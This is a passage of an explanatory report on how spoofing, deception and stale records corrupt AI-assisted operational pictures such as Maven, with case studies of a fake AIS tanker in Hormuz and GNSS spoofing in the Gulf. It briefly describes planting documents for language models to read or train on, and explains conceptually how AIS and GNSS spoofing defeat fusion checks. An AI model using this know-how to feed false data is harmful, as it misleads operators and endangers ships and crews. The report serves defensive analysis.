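# False data in shared situational awareness: spoofing, deception and data corruption in AI-based operational pictures

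## How a common operational picture is built and where false data can enter

A common operational picture ("the picture" for short) is a single display of who and what is where, shared by everyone who must act on it. Armed forces, coast guards and shipping companies use these displays for situational awareness, which means knowing what is present, what it is doing and what it is likely to do next. A staff officer ashore and the captain of a patrol vessel can plan together from the same map without first settling whose plot of the other ships is right. However, an error on that map reaches both of them at once, and they cannot detect it by comparing their displays.

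Nextgov's *Defense COPs out to UDOP* (2003) quotes the US Defense Department's definition of a common operational picture as "a single identical display of relevant information shared by more than one command". The article also reports that some officials objected to the word "identical" and wanted each user to pull what he or she needed from a common stock of data. Sõnaveeb's *COP*, an entry in an Estonian database of military terms, gives both meanings, the identical display and the picture that suits its user but rests on common data. The difference matters less for false data than it seems to, because two officers who see the same hostile ship on quite different screens may be relying on the same record.

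The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Operating Policy* for the Global Command and Control System-Joint designates that system as the US source of record for the global operational picture. According to AFCEA's *DISA C2 Upgrade Dramatically Expands Target Tracking*, an upgrade raised the system's capacity from thousands of moving objects to nearly a million. Nobody can check that many objects by eye, so software has to do most of the searching and matching, and people see what it passes on.

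### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon, has an unusually full public record for a system of this kind. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces it to Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google left the programme in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main industrial partner.

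In 2024, the copy of Maven used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. CSIS takes this number from a book by Katrina Manson and adds that, according to people in the industry, it has grown significantly since. Analysts used to consult separate terminals, some in different places, and work from printouts. Maven puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, also lists troop records, logistics and supply chain status.

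All US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces by region or function, now use Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a senior Pentagon official's figures of about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. Since 1 October the Marine Corps has been opening accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands its licence covers. The older system holds the formal title, but Vincent describes Maven as becoming the cornerstone of the plan to merge scattered command systems into one picture.

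NATO's version of the Maven Smart System reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* omits the word "technical", but the distinction matters because the wider roll-out to subordinate headquarters was still to come. NATO holds the data on its own servers, and the system can run language models from Mistral of France and Meta of the United States. The alliance's accreditation board has also cleared it for NATO's classified network. Such clearance mainly concerns who can enter a network and what they can reach there, so it may not stop a forged radio message from a ship, which arrives through a legitimate feed.

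Poland has also signed a contract for Maven, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026).

### One vessel, from sensor to summary

Suppose a grey vessel, forty metres long, leaves a small harbour at dusk. Sensors must first measure it, and they differ in what they measure. A radar times the echo of a pulse, which gives distance and direction. A camera on a drone records light. Both observe the vessel itself, whereas a receiver for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio broadcast by which ships report their identity and position, records what the ship's own equipment transmits about the ship.

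The drone's camera provides only an image and a line of sight. To place the vessel on a map, software combines that line with the drone's position, which usually comes from a global navigation satellite system (GNSS) such as GPS or Galileo. If the drone's position is wrong by five kilometres, the software will misplace every vessel in the video by about five kilometres, even if the image is sharp.

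The next step is detection. A recognition model, which is software that has learned from labelled images to find objects, searches the video. For each object it detects, it returns a box around a patch of pixels, a label such as "patrol boat" and a score that reflects how well the pixels fit what the model has learned. Engineers choose the score above which a box appears on the screen. A lower threshold catches more real boats but also produces more false alarms. In Maven the box is yellow, and Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes blue outlines for friendly forces and for zones that no one may strike. Human analysts remain responsible for confirming the labels, according to CSIS. How often such models err in the field depends heavily on terrain, weather and what the enemy has done to the scene.

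The software must then decide whether it is already following this boat. A track is the system's running estimate of one object's identity, position and movement. Suppose a track was heading east at 12 knots ten minutes ago. The software predicts a point two nautical miles further east and draws a region, called a gate, around it. If the expected error is 0.3 nautical miles and the gate is three times as wide, a detection 0.4 nautical miles from the predicted point can join the track, while one five nautical miles away starts a new track. Real systems also weigh speed, size and competing tracks. A detection that joins a track inherits the track's history, including its name. A false name added to a track early can therefore stay there through many accurate measurements.

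Sensor fusion combines reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate. For position, a common method is an average in which each source counts in proportion to its precision. With two reported positions x₁ and x₂ and expected errors σ₁ and σ₂, the fused position is

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

If the radar has an expected error of 100 metres and the AIS broadcast one of 10 metres, the broadcast receives about 99% of the weight. When the two disagree by 200 metres, which is within the range of ordinary radar error, the fused position is about 2 metres from the ship's reported position and 198 metres from the radar position. This weighting is correct if the broadcast is genuine, but if an adversary controls the broadcast, the formula gives the most weight to the adversary's data.

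The system then plots the fused estimate on the map as a symbol. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, describes a live, synchronised view across Maven's interfaces, so everyone with access to that layer soon sees a new symbol. Because a symbol has only one position and one colour, it doesn't show the uncertainty in the estimate unless the designers have added a way to display it.

Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform connects language models to Maven. CSIS describes several tools built on the platform, including Maven Threads, which analyses documents that users upload, and Maven Agent Studio, which provides assistants that have access to an organisation's own information. In one demonstration, Maven took in detections from an outside recognition system, and an AI agent answered questions about them in plain language. A former technical chief of Maven told Manson that language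 models can absorb thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts interpret what an adversary intends. A well-known 1991 scheme from a working group of the US Joint Directors of Laboratories divides fusion into levels, from raw signals through single objects to whole situations and their likely consequences. Language models thus now work at the upper levels, where staff officers used to combine information in their heads.

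*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline, describes officials who used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. A senior reader of such a brief may never see the yellow box or the pixels inside it.

The language models used in Maven have been changing. CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reported in March 2026 that several of Maven's prompts and workflows had been built with Anthropic's Claude. In September a Pentagon official said that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The BBC's sources, however, said that the department, which had embedded Claude in Maven and elsewhere, was still using it until about the end of that month.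 The dates matter because tests of how one language model handles a misleading document reveal little about its replacement, and outsiders cannot tell which model would have needed testing.

Finally, users act on the picture. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* describes a public demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. A few clicks turn an object on the map into a detection, which enters a workflow. The software then proposes courses of action and suitable weapons, and the user picks one and acts on it. This work used to require eight or nine separate systems, and people moved detections from one to the next by hand. That process was slower, but it gave several people a chance to notice that something did not fit.

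CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour. Its most striking evidence is that about 20 people in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS gives no rate of mistaken targets for this comparison, so the evidence supports the claim about speed much better than the claim about rigour. According to Stanley's figures, which Harper reports, Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or roughly one every four minutes around the clock. This indicates how much checking is needed at that pace, though not how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams work in parallel. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), citing Reuters, reports Palantir's position that people remain responsible for selecting and approving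 targets, but those people depend largely on the same picture.

### Error, deception and spoofing

Data can be false without any enemy action, as when a sensor drifts out of adjustment, a clerk types the wrong digit, or a building changes its use and nobody updates the file. Deception requires someone who wants the observer to believe something untrue. Spoofing is one form of deception, in which someone sends a counterfeit signal or message that a receiver accepts as real. A decoy, a physical object built to be mistaken for a real target, deceives without spoofing. The camera records the decoy accurately, and the error lies in the conclusion drawn from the image. Jamming is a separate category that drowns a signal in noise so that nobody can receive it. Operators can often see that a jammed feed has gone missing, whereas a successfully spoofed feed looks normal.

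Deliberate and accidental errors can look identical on the map, but they require different defences. A spoofed transmission and a typing error can both put a ship in the same wrong place. Accidental errors occur regardless of what the checks look for, so last year's error rate is a fair guide to this year's as long as conditions hold. An adversary can study the checks and choose the time, place and kind of error that suits the plan. Authentication, which confirms who sent a message, stops an outsider from posing as a friendly radar. It does not stop an insider, meaning a person or device with valid credentials, from supplying false data, or an honest operator from forwarding a stale file.

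### Seven points of entry

The chain offers openings from the first measurement to the last database query. In the table they run roughly from the sensor inwards.

| Entry point | What goes wrong there | Where it meets the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported identity | A ship broadcasts a name or number that belongs to another ship | Measurement, then the name on the track |
| Navigation signal | A transmitter imitates GNSS satellites, and a receiver computes a false position | Measurement, including the position of the sensor itself |
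| Scene | A decoy, camouflage or an adversarial pattern (a change to an image or object, designed to make a recognition model err) misleads the model | Detection |
| Image file | Someone alters a satellite image or generates one that no satellite took | Detection, or an analyst's own reading |
| Network member | A sensor or unit with valid credentials reports objects that do not exist, or leaves out objects that do | Association and fusion |
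| Text | Someone plants a document where a language model will read it or train on it, one form of data poisoning | Summary |
| Stored record | An old, mistaken or misplaced entry passes for current fact, a problem at issue in the 2026 strike on Minab in Iran | Any step that consults a database |

The stage at which false data enters affects what can contradict it. If a ship broadcasts a false position in an empty stretch of sea, radar can expose the error because it measures position independently. There may be no sensor that can check a database entry on what a building is for, and none can check a sentence in a brief. At these later stages, the best protection tends to be provenance, a checkable record of where a piece of data came from and what was done to it. Provenance is different from the labels that military data already carry. Rozouvan notes that NATO's version of Maven complies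 with the alliance standards STANAG 4774 and 4778, which cover confidentiality labels and how they are bound to data. These labels govern who may read a report, so a false report can still be correctly labelled.

### What a second report is worth

Most defences of the picture come down to asking for confirmation from another source. How much confirmation is worth can be calculated. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a ship is hostile (H) after a report (R) has come in:

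P(H | R) = P(R | H) × P(H) / [P(R | H) × P(H) + P(R | not H) × P(not H)]

If 100 of 10,000 ships are hostile, the prior probability that any given ship is hostile, before any report, is 1%. Suppose a sensor flags 90% of the hostile ships and mistakenly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It then flags 585 ships, 90 hostile and 495 harmless, so only about 15% of the flagged ships are hostile. The sensor is reasonably accurate, but harmless ships outnumber hostile ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms.

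Of the ships flagged by the first sensor, a second sensor of the same quality with independent errors would also flag 81 of the 90 hostile ones but only about 25 of the 495 harmless ones. A ship flagged by both sensors has about a 77% probability of being hostile, compared with 15% for a ship flagged by the first alone. Fusion is attractive because of this increase, which depends on two assumptions that an adversary can break.

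| Reports on the ship | Hostile ships with these reports | Harmless ships with these reports | Probability that the ship is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Two independent reports | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Two reports from one source | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Two reports, where half of the first sensor's false alarms also trip the second | 81 | 248 | 25% |
| Two reports, with spoofing that raises false alarms to 50% in each sensor | 81 | 2,475 | 3% |

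The spoofing row shows the dangerous case, because nothing in the software changes. A program that still assumes a false-alarm rate of 5% displays 77% when the evidence justifies about 3%. Even 3% is too high if a single transmitter fools both sensors, because the calculation assumes that their false alarms are independent. In that case, the figure falls below 2%.

The same arithmetic applies to hiding a ship. When one sensor flags a ship and a second sensor covering the same water does not, the probability drops from 15% to about 2%, so an adversary who conceals a real warship from one sensor nearly cancels a true report from the other. The prior can also be corrupted. If a planted document or a stale record leads the staff to start from 10% instead of 1%, a single ordinary report raises the probability to 67%, even when every sensor is working correctly.

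Fusion starts from error rates measured earlier, generally without this adversary present. Operators can watch for changes in how often each sensor flags ships. In the example, each sensor normally flags about 6% of all ships but flags about half under the spoofing attack, which any monitoring program should catch. A patient adversary would attack more narrowly. Twenty false contacts may be enough if they all appear in one strait on one night, yet among the 10,000 ships they raise the number of flags only from 585 to 605, which is well within ordinary variation.

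Fusion depends just as much on the independence of its sources, which a count of sources does not measure. Central Command's 179 feeds are 179 independent sources only if they do not share satellites, suppliers, recognition models or databases. One false navigation signal can corrupt the AIS positions of two ships. Headquarters can receive a drone detection directly and again in a report from a unit that watched the same video. Language models can duplicate evidence more subtly. A model summarises a detection in a brief, somebody uploads the brief as a document, and a model writing the next summary counts the document and the detection as two pieces of evidence.

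Software that tracks provenance can avoid much of this by counting origins instead of reports. Where the origin is unknown, a cautious designer can treat all agreeing reports as one. But as the same table shows, two sensors that really were independent would then yield 15% instead of 77%, and a real hostile ship could be mistaken for a probable false alarm.

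## False ship identities: the tanker Khat Shekan, November 2026

In late November 2026, public ship-tracking maps showed a supertanker named Khat Shekan, Persian for "Line Breaker", in the Strait of Hormuz, apparently sailing past the US naval blockade of Iran. Analysts who looked for the ship found no sign that it existed. The false data entered at the start of the chain, in an AIS message, which is a ship's report about itself. The sender may not have needed to break into any system, because AIS accepts any message in the right format.

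### What an AIS message contains

International rules require AIS on nearly all large merchant ships, mainly so they can avoid one another in darkness and fog. While a ship is under way, its transponder sends its position, course and speed every two to ten seconds, along with its Maritime Mobile Service Identity (MMSI), a nine-digit radio number. Every six minutes a longer message adds the ship's name, call sign, dimensions, destination and draught (how deep the hull sits in the water). The position normally comes from the ship's GNSS receiver, but the crew types in the destination and draught.

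The longer message also has a field for the ship's International Maritime Organization (IMO) number, a seven-digit number that stays with the hull until it is scrapped, even if the ship's name, owner or flag changes. The MMSI is assigned to the ship's radio installation and normally changes when the ship changes flag. Of the two numbers, only the MMSI appears in the frequent position reports, so tracking software uses it to join them into a track. The IMO number is sent less often, and a transponder still works if that field is empty.

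The transmitter adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message's contents, so that a receiver can check that the message arrived undamaged. A forger's equipment also computes a correct checksum. Nothing in the message proves who sent it, and adding such proof would be difficult. A position report has 168 bits, and a common type of digital signature would add 512 more, on radio channels that are already crowded in busy waters. Every ship would also need a secret key, and every receiver would need a trusted list of the matching public keys.

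Tracking platforms gather messages from satellites and shore stations. Volunteers run many of the shore stations, which forward what they receive over the internet. A false message can therefore start as a radio signal or enter later through a station's feed, and the two look the same on the map.

### Four days in November

The false tanker appeared when many people were expecting real tankers to try to run the blockade. According to Freedom Bunker's *They’ll All Be At The Bottom Of The Sea* (2026), the Tehran outlet Hamshahri reported on 20 November that 14 tankers were ready to do so at Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. The same day, two American research groups judged that Iran would probably try within days. An adviser to United Against Nuclear Iran, a pressure group, called the plan "farcical" and pointed to satellite monitoring that had shown no significant loading at Kharg for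 some time.

On Saturday 21 November, at least two accounts posted on X that the first attempt might have begun. One user, whose post is reproduced in Newmoney's *Στενά του Ορμούζ*, inferred from the ship's name that its mission was to break the blockade. The same user claimed to be confident, based on the reported draught of 22.5 metres, that it was a supertanker full of crude oil. The name, draught and position had all come from one unknown sender, so their agreement did not confirm any of them.

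The claim spread anyway. The Egyptian outlet El Balad, in *بالقرب من مضيق هرمز.. ناقلة نفط ترفع علم إيران تسعى لكسر الحصار*, described the tanker moving near the strait at dawn on Sunday and repeated the inference from the draught, but added that nobody could yet confirm the cargo. Gregory Brew, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, was more careful, pointing out in *نفتکش خط‌شکن با پرچم ایران در تنگه هرمز*, carried by the news aggregator HeadTopics, that the signal had appeared suddenly, with no sign of a departure from Kharg, and that Iranian ships often broadcast false positions. If this position was accurate, the ship would reach the blockade line on Sunday or early on Monday.

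TankerTrackers, a company that follows oil shipments by satellite, quickly rejected the signal. Euronews' *Tracker says Iranian tanker reported in Strait of Hormuz is fake* (2026) was online before 11 a.m. Central European time on Sunday. MarineTraffic, whose map had shown the ship, published an analysis the same day and concluded that someone was spoofing AIS. Proto Thema reproduces the analysis in *Μυστήριο με το ιρανικό τάνκερ που δήθεν έσπασε τον αμερικανικό αποκλεισμό*.

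The false signals continued after two tracking companies publicly exposed them. By Monday, about a day later, the signals placed the tanker beyond the US forces, according to a Bloomberg report in gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026). Getting past those forces would have been a first since the United States reimposed the blockade in July. An operational picture needs some way to attach the companies' finding to the track itself, or an officer who comes on duty on Monday will see only a ship that appears to have passed the blockade.

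### The checks that exposed it

Analysts compared the broadcast with registers, with other trackers' records and with satellite images.

| Check | Result | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| IMO number | None, gCaptain reports | A real ship can leave the field empty |
| Search for the MMSI in the IMO's database | No entry, only a notice that the database shows ships in service | A real ship can transmit a false MMSI |
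| Call sign | It belonged to the Stolt Bobcat, a Liberian-flagged tanker then in Tarragona, Spain, according to HeadTopics | A real ship can borrow a call sign |
| Earlier voyages | None before Sunday | An old ship under a new identity has no history either |
| Rival platforms | Absent from Bloomberg, Starboard, Kpler, Vortexa and the ship database Equasis | Platforms may share registers, or may filter out odd messages |
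| Satellite imagery | No matching vessel at the reported position, MarineTraffic found | The image must cover the right place at the right time |

Some of the rows are not independent findings. The missing IMO number, the failed MMSI search and the absence from Equasis largely reflect the single fact that no register listed this identity. A ship without an IMO number will be missing from databases that file ships by IMO number. These findings show that the identity was false, but a real tanker could still have been sailing under it. Only the imagery is direct evidence of whether a ship was there, so it matters most.

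Reports disagree about the ship's destination: gCaptain gives the Chinese port of Zhoushan, and HeadTopics gives Nigeria. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026) offers a possible explanation for Nigeria: the destination field contained only the words "OIL TERMINAL", which was matched to a Nigerian terminal. To meet the stated arrival time, the ship would then have had to travel from Iran to Nigeria in a few hours. Because crews type the destination as free text, software has to guess which port they mean, and on screen that guess can look like a reported fact.

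### Why the error was dangerous

American forces used weapons to enforce the blockade that the Khat Shekan seemed to defy. On the Sunday of the false track, Fox News asked President Trump about the reported convoy of 14 tankers. According to Freedom Bunker, he said that he hoped Iran would try and that the ships would end up "at the bottom of the sea". He was not speaking about the Khat Shekan, but anyone watching the map could connect the two.

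Four days later a US aircraft fired into the stern of the Pacific Archer, a bulk carrier that had left the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas, and disabled its propulsion without harming the crew. Inquisitr's *U.S. aircraft disables propulsion of commercial ship after Iran blockade breach attempt* reports that this was the sixth ship US forces had disabled since the blockade resumed in the summer, and that another 158 had complied and turned away. In June, according to Indian officials, a US strike on the tanker Settebello had killed three Indian sailors.

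There was no ship at the false position to sink, and none of these accounts describes a US response to the false track. Central Command says its forces give merchant ships several warnings before opening fire, so they normally have to find the ship first. The greater danger is to a real ship nearby with its AIS switched off. Because a radar detection takes on the name of the track it joins, a silent tanker passing near the false position could have been labelled Khat Shekan on the screen, with radar apparently confirming the broadcast. Its crew might then have ignored radio calls to a ship of another name, which would have looked like defiance.

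Real violence in the area added to the confusion. On Sunday evening the UK Maritime Trade Operations centre, which relays warnings to merchant ships, announced an incident between a tanker and military forces in the Gulf of Oman but did not name the tanker. Anyone who still had the Khat Shekan on the map could easily have mistaken it for the tanker involved.

### Who sent the signal

Nobody has publicly established who sent the messages, from where, or whether they ever went out by radio. FleetLeaks notes that no open source attributes them to Iran's government, the Revolutionary Guard or anyone else. The analysts interviewed by Bloomberg suggested that Tehran might be showing how much harder it could make monitoring the oil trade. The name and the timing make this motive plausible, but no technical evidence supports it.

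Iranian media carried doubts and denials, which suggests they were not defending a deception. Tabnak reported TankerTrackers' denial in *تانکر ترکرز عبور نفتکش ایرانی را تکذیب کرد*. The Tasnim news agency, which is close to the Revolutionary Guard, wrote on 22 November that no competent authority had confirmed any convoy, but that planning to break the blockade was certain, according to HeadTopics' *تسنیم*. A day later Iran's state broadcaster denied that any convoy had sailed and blamed misread ship-tracking data, as TASS reported in *Reports of tanker convoy sent to break through US blockade false*. These reports do not clear the Iranian state, since one office could send a signal without another knowing, and a demonstration of capability works even after everyone has seen through it.

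A prank is also possible. Seatrade Maritime's *The rise of AIS ‘trolling’ in the Strait of Hormuz* describes ships with names such as "Craiglist Crude" on the public map. No officer on a ship's bridge would mistake that for a normal tanker, but an analyst quoted in the article says someone still has to check, filter and explain every such anomaly. He thinks the sender may gain nothing more than attention or disruption. The borrowed call sign and the missing hull number fit either a prank or a political message. They fit less well with an attempt to hide a particular cargo, because a smuggler has little reason to advertise a blockade run in the ship's name.

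### Borrowed, invented and real identities

A more careful forger would fill in the IMO field. Every IMO number contains a simple check against typing errors: multiply the first six digits by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, add the results, and the last digit of the sum must equal the seventh digit of the number. Lloyd's List describes the tanker Tia, under US sanctions since August 2024, which in May 2025 appeared under the name Arcusat with the number 1095337. For that number the sum is

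1×7 + 0×6 + 9×5 + 5×4 + 3×3 + 3×2 = 87

The sum and the number both end in 7, so the number passes the arithmetic test. But it isn't in the IMO's database, so software that runs only that test would accept a number that a database lookup would reject.

Other ships have used numbers that are in the register. *Iran-Linked Tanker Used a Norwegian Ship's ID* (Teige, 2026) recounts reporting by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that the tanker Rich Starry, also under US sanctions, sailed repeatedly through Hormuz in June 2026 with the number of the Bow Clipper. A yard in India had dismantled the Bow Clipper, a Norwegian company's tanker, the year before. In March, The National (2026) followed a "zombie" ship, the trade's term for a vessel using a scrapped ship's identity, which carried cargo out through the strait as the Jamal and then headed back in, presumably for more. Lloyd's List found another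 tanker using the number of a Chinese tug. To catch these cases, a program has to check whether the ship registered under the number still exists and whether it is a tanker.

Such comparisons cannot detect a false position when the ship is real, in service and correctly described. In June 2021 AIS data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen leaving Odesa and approaching Sevastopol, the main base of Russia's Black Sea Fleet in occupied Crimea, while live webcams showed both ships still at the quay in Odesa. A few days later the Defender did sail through waters off Crimea, and Russia claimed to have fired warning shots. A false track of a NATO warship heading for a Russian base could have served as a pretext for a more serious confrontation.

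The two ships were part of a larger pattern. SkyTruth's *systematic data analysis reveals false vessel tracks* (July 2021) found simulated positions for a number of ships, including military vessels. Analysts at SkyTruth, which studies the environment from satellite data, and its partner Global Fishing Watch had long seen ships reported in impossible places, such as Antarctica and the Utah desert. Those positions were obviously wrong, but a false track of a warship approaching a naval base is plausible, so a filter for impossible positions would let it through.

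Warships also attract forgers because the international rules on AIS do not bind them and they often sail without transmitting. When a merchant ship is transmitting its true position, a false report under its number produces two positions for one ship, and software can flag the conflict. A warship that is not transmitting produces no AIS signal to conflict with the false report.

### Sensors that the ship does not control

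The remedy in all these cases is to observe the ship itself. Imaging radar satellites send microwave pulses towards the sea and record the echoes. Smooth water reflects most of the energy away from the satellite, while the corners and flat surfaces of a steel ship send much of it back, so the ship appears as a bright patch on a dark background. This works at night and through cloud. Detection software finds patches that stand out from their surroundings, estimates their length and compares them with the AIS positions at the time of the image.

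The comparison needs some tolerance. A radar satellite builds its image partly from frequency shifts in the echoes, and a moving ship adds a shift of its own. The ship then appears displaced along the satellite's path by roughly

displacement = R × v / V

where R is the distance from satellite to ship, v is the ship's speed towards or away from the satellite and V is the satellite's speed. At a distance of 850 kilometres, with v at 4 metres per second and V at 7,500, the displacement is about 450 metres, more than the length of a supertanker. Software that insists on an exact match will declare honest ships false. If it allows several kilometres in a crowded strait, it may match a false report to somebody else's ship.

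The tanker Skipper shows the method working well. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) examined its track from the previous July, when the Skipper reported a voyage towards Iraqi waters in the north-western Persian Gulf. The movements looked unrealistic. At 02:39 UTC on 6 July the European radar satellite Sentinel-1 passed over the reported position, and its image showed no ship there, although a 333-metre hull should have been clearly visible. Hours earlier the ship had suffered satellite-navigation interference, which makes ships report false positions without their crews' knowledge, but SkyTruth judged that the later falsification was probably deliberate. That judgement depends on the shape of the track, so it is less certain than the finding that the position was wrong, which the image proves.

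Optical satellites need daylight and a clear sky, but they show the layout and colour of a deck, which can identify a particular ship. According to Scientific American, TankerTrackers has photographed and traced thousands of tankers for comparison. The magazine also reports that the Skipper broadcast a position off Guyana in late October 2025 while images placed it near Venezuela. Investigators can add records from port agents and ship brokers, which do not depend on the ship's transmitter but may depend on people with an interest in the cargo.

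Radio emissions offer a third kind of evidence. Several satellites flying in formation receive the same transmission at slightly different times, and a difference of one microsecond means that the signal travelled 300 metres further to one of them. Each pair of satellites narrows the transmitter's position to a curve, and the curves from several pairs cross near its true location. Frequency shifts help in the same way. Analysts can then compare the transmitter's location with the position given in the AIS message. For the Khat Shekan, this could distinguish a transmitter aboard a vessel from one on shore. If the message had instead entered through an internet feed, satellites monitoring the strait at the time should have received no transmission. No published account gives such a result.

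The Skipper case shows that the checks can work, but it does not provide an error rate. SkyTruth examined a ship that the authorities had already intercepted, and nobody publishes a list of false tracks that went unnoticed. Error rates for detection software come from tests on stored images, where detections are often checked against honest AIS broadcasts. These tests measure only the software, not the wait for the next satellite. Ships that broadcast honestly may also be easier to detect than ships whose crews are trying to hide.

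### False ships and silent ships

A single ship can put a false position on the map while its real position goes unreported. The Conversation's *We tracked a North Korean dark ship* follows the New Konk, a tanker that stopped transmitting in the East China Sea in April 2023. Ten days later its signal reappeared off southern China, but satellite images showed that the ship had never left its original location. If an operator had deleted the false position, the real tanker would still have been missing from the map.

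Switching off AIS is also weaker evidence of bad intent than broadcasting a false identity. On 31 July 2026 the supertanker Kiku switched off its AIS near Dubai, a month after an Iranian drone had struck the ship but failed to explode. FleetLeaks' *Middle Eastern Oil Producers Outmaneuver Iran* (2026) explains that the Kiku was joining the night crossings that the US Navy escorts through Hormuz with transponders off. In May the maritime intelligence company Windward had described commercial traffic in the strait as increasingly dark, according to The Maritime Executive's *Greek Tanker Carrying Iraqi Oil Appears to Stop Before US Blockade* (2026). Windward also used the military term "EMCON" (emission control), which means limiting a vessel's radio and radar transmissions. A ship that does this thoroughly can't be located through AIS or its other radio signals, only by imaging or a nearby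 radar.

The time between satellite passes matters much more for detecting silent ships than false ones. Suppose that a tanker takes eight hours to cross a strait, that a radar satellite images the area once every 24 hours and that the software detects 95% of ships of that size. The chance of detecting a silent crossing is 8/24 × 0.95, or about 32%, so about two out of three crossings go undetected. A false ship that stays on the map for the whole 24 hours has a reported position at the moment of the pass, so the analyst knows where to look. The software would miss a real ship there only 5% of the time, so finding no ship at that position is strong evidence that the reported ship is false.

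Each Sentinel-1 satellite repeats the same ground track only every 12 days, although neighbouring tracks overlap and give additional views. Commercial radar satellites can return within hours if somebody orders an image. But even then, a tanker can be 78 nautical miles away after six hours at 13 knots, the speed the Kiku kept up before it went silent. A radar image can also show a hull of the right length without showing the ship's name.

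Missed detections can also make honest ships look false when software checks every ship at once. If a single image covers the reported positions of 200 honest ships and one false one, a detection rate of 95% would leave, on average, ten honest ships without a radar match, making the false ship one of eleven suspects. A second image with independent errors would reduce the number of honest suspects to an average of 0.5. However, misses tend to repeat when their cause persists, for example when a small boat lies against a steel pier. A supertanker in open water is one of the easiest targets to detect. An empty image would have been much weaker evidence if the Khat Shekan had claimed to be a 20-metre patrol boat close to shore.

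## False positions: satellite-navigation spoofing in the Gulf, 2026

A ship can broadcast its real name and number and still appear in the wrong place, because its AIS transmitter takes the position from a satellite-navigation (GNSS) receiver. During the 2026 war with Iran, interference with GNSS signals put hundreds of ships at false positions on tracking maps, some of them at airports or in the desert. The register checks that exposed the Khat Shekan cannot detect these false positions, because the ships are real.

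### How a receiver computes position and time

Each navigation satellite transmits a repeating code, along with data on its own orbit and clock. The receiver generates the same code and shifts its copy in time until the copy lines up with the incoming signal. The shift shows how long the signal took to arrive, roughly 70 to 85 thousandths of a second for GPS, and multiplying that delay by the speed of light gives a distance. But the receiver's clock is a cheap one, and if it is wrong by a thousandth of a second, every distance is wrong by 300 kilometres. Engineers therefore call the measured value a pseudorange:

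ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b + eᵢ

Here ρᵢ is the pseudorange to satellite i, x is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's position, c is the speed of light, b is the error of the receiver's clock and eᵢ covers small errors from the atmosphere and the electronics. The three position coordinates and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. It calculates the position and clock error that best fit all the pseudoranges, which is why GNSS supplies exact time as well as position.

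Suppose one satellite is low in the east and another is low in the west. If the eastern signal arrives 10 microseconds early and the western one 10 microseconds late, the computed position moves about three kilometres east. If every signal arrives 10 microseconds late, the computed time changes but the position does not.

A spoofer creates such shifts by transmitting imitations of the satellite signals. The codes of the civilian signals are public, and the real signals are so weak when they reach the ground that a low-power imitation can drown them out. Jacobs, in *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz*, compares the real signals to the power of a 20-watt light bulb spread across the Earth. Todd Humphreys points out in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) that many ships are easy targets because they receive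 only the oldest civilian GPS signal, L1 C/A.

### Why many ships fail together

If one antenna transmits counterfeits of all the satellites, a ship at distance d from that antenna measures

ρᵢ = |f − sᵢ| + c·b + d

where f is the false position that the spoofer has chosen. The distance d is the same for every satellite, so in the calculation it looks exactly like a clock error. A ship three kilometres from the antenna and another thirty kilometres away both compute the position f. Only their clocks differ, by 90 microseconds. Ships scattered across a wide stretch of water can thus end up on top of one another on the map.

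The AIS transmitter then broadcasts whatever position the receiver supplies. Many AIS units have their own GNSS receiver, but it is on the same ship and can accept the same counterfeit signal. Zak Kassas, an engineer who studies alternatives to GPS, describes in The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* how the false position reaches nearby ships, shore authorities, insurers and tracking companies. A single spoofing transmitter can make two hundred ships broadcast the same false position, which may look like two hundred independent reports.

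Trackers and journalists commonly call all of this jamming, although a precise position at an airport suggests spoofing. Most published counts mix the two.

### What the trackers counted

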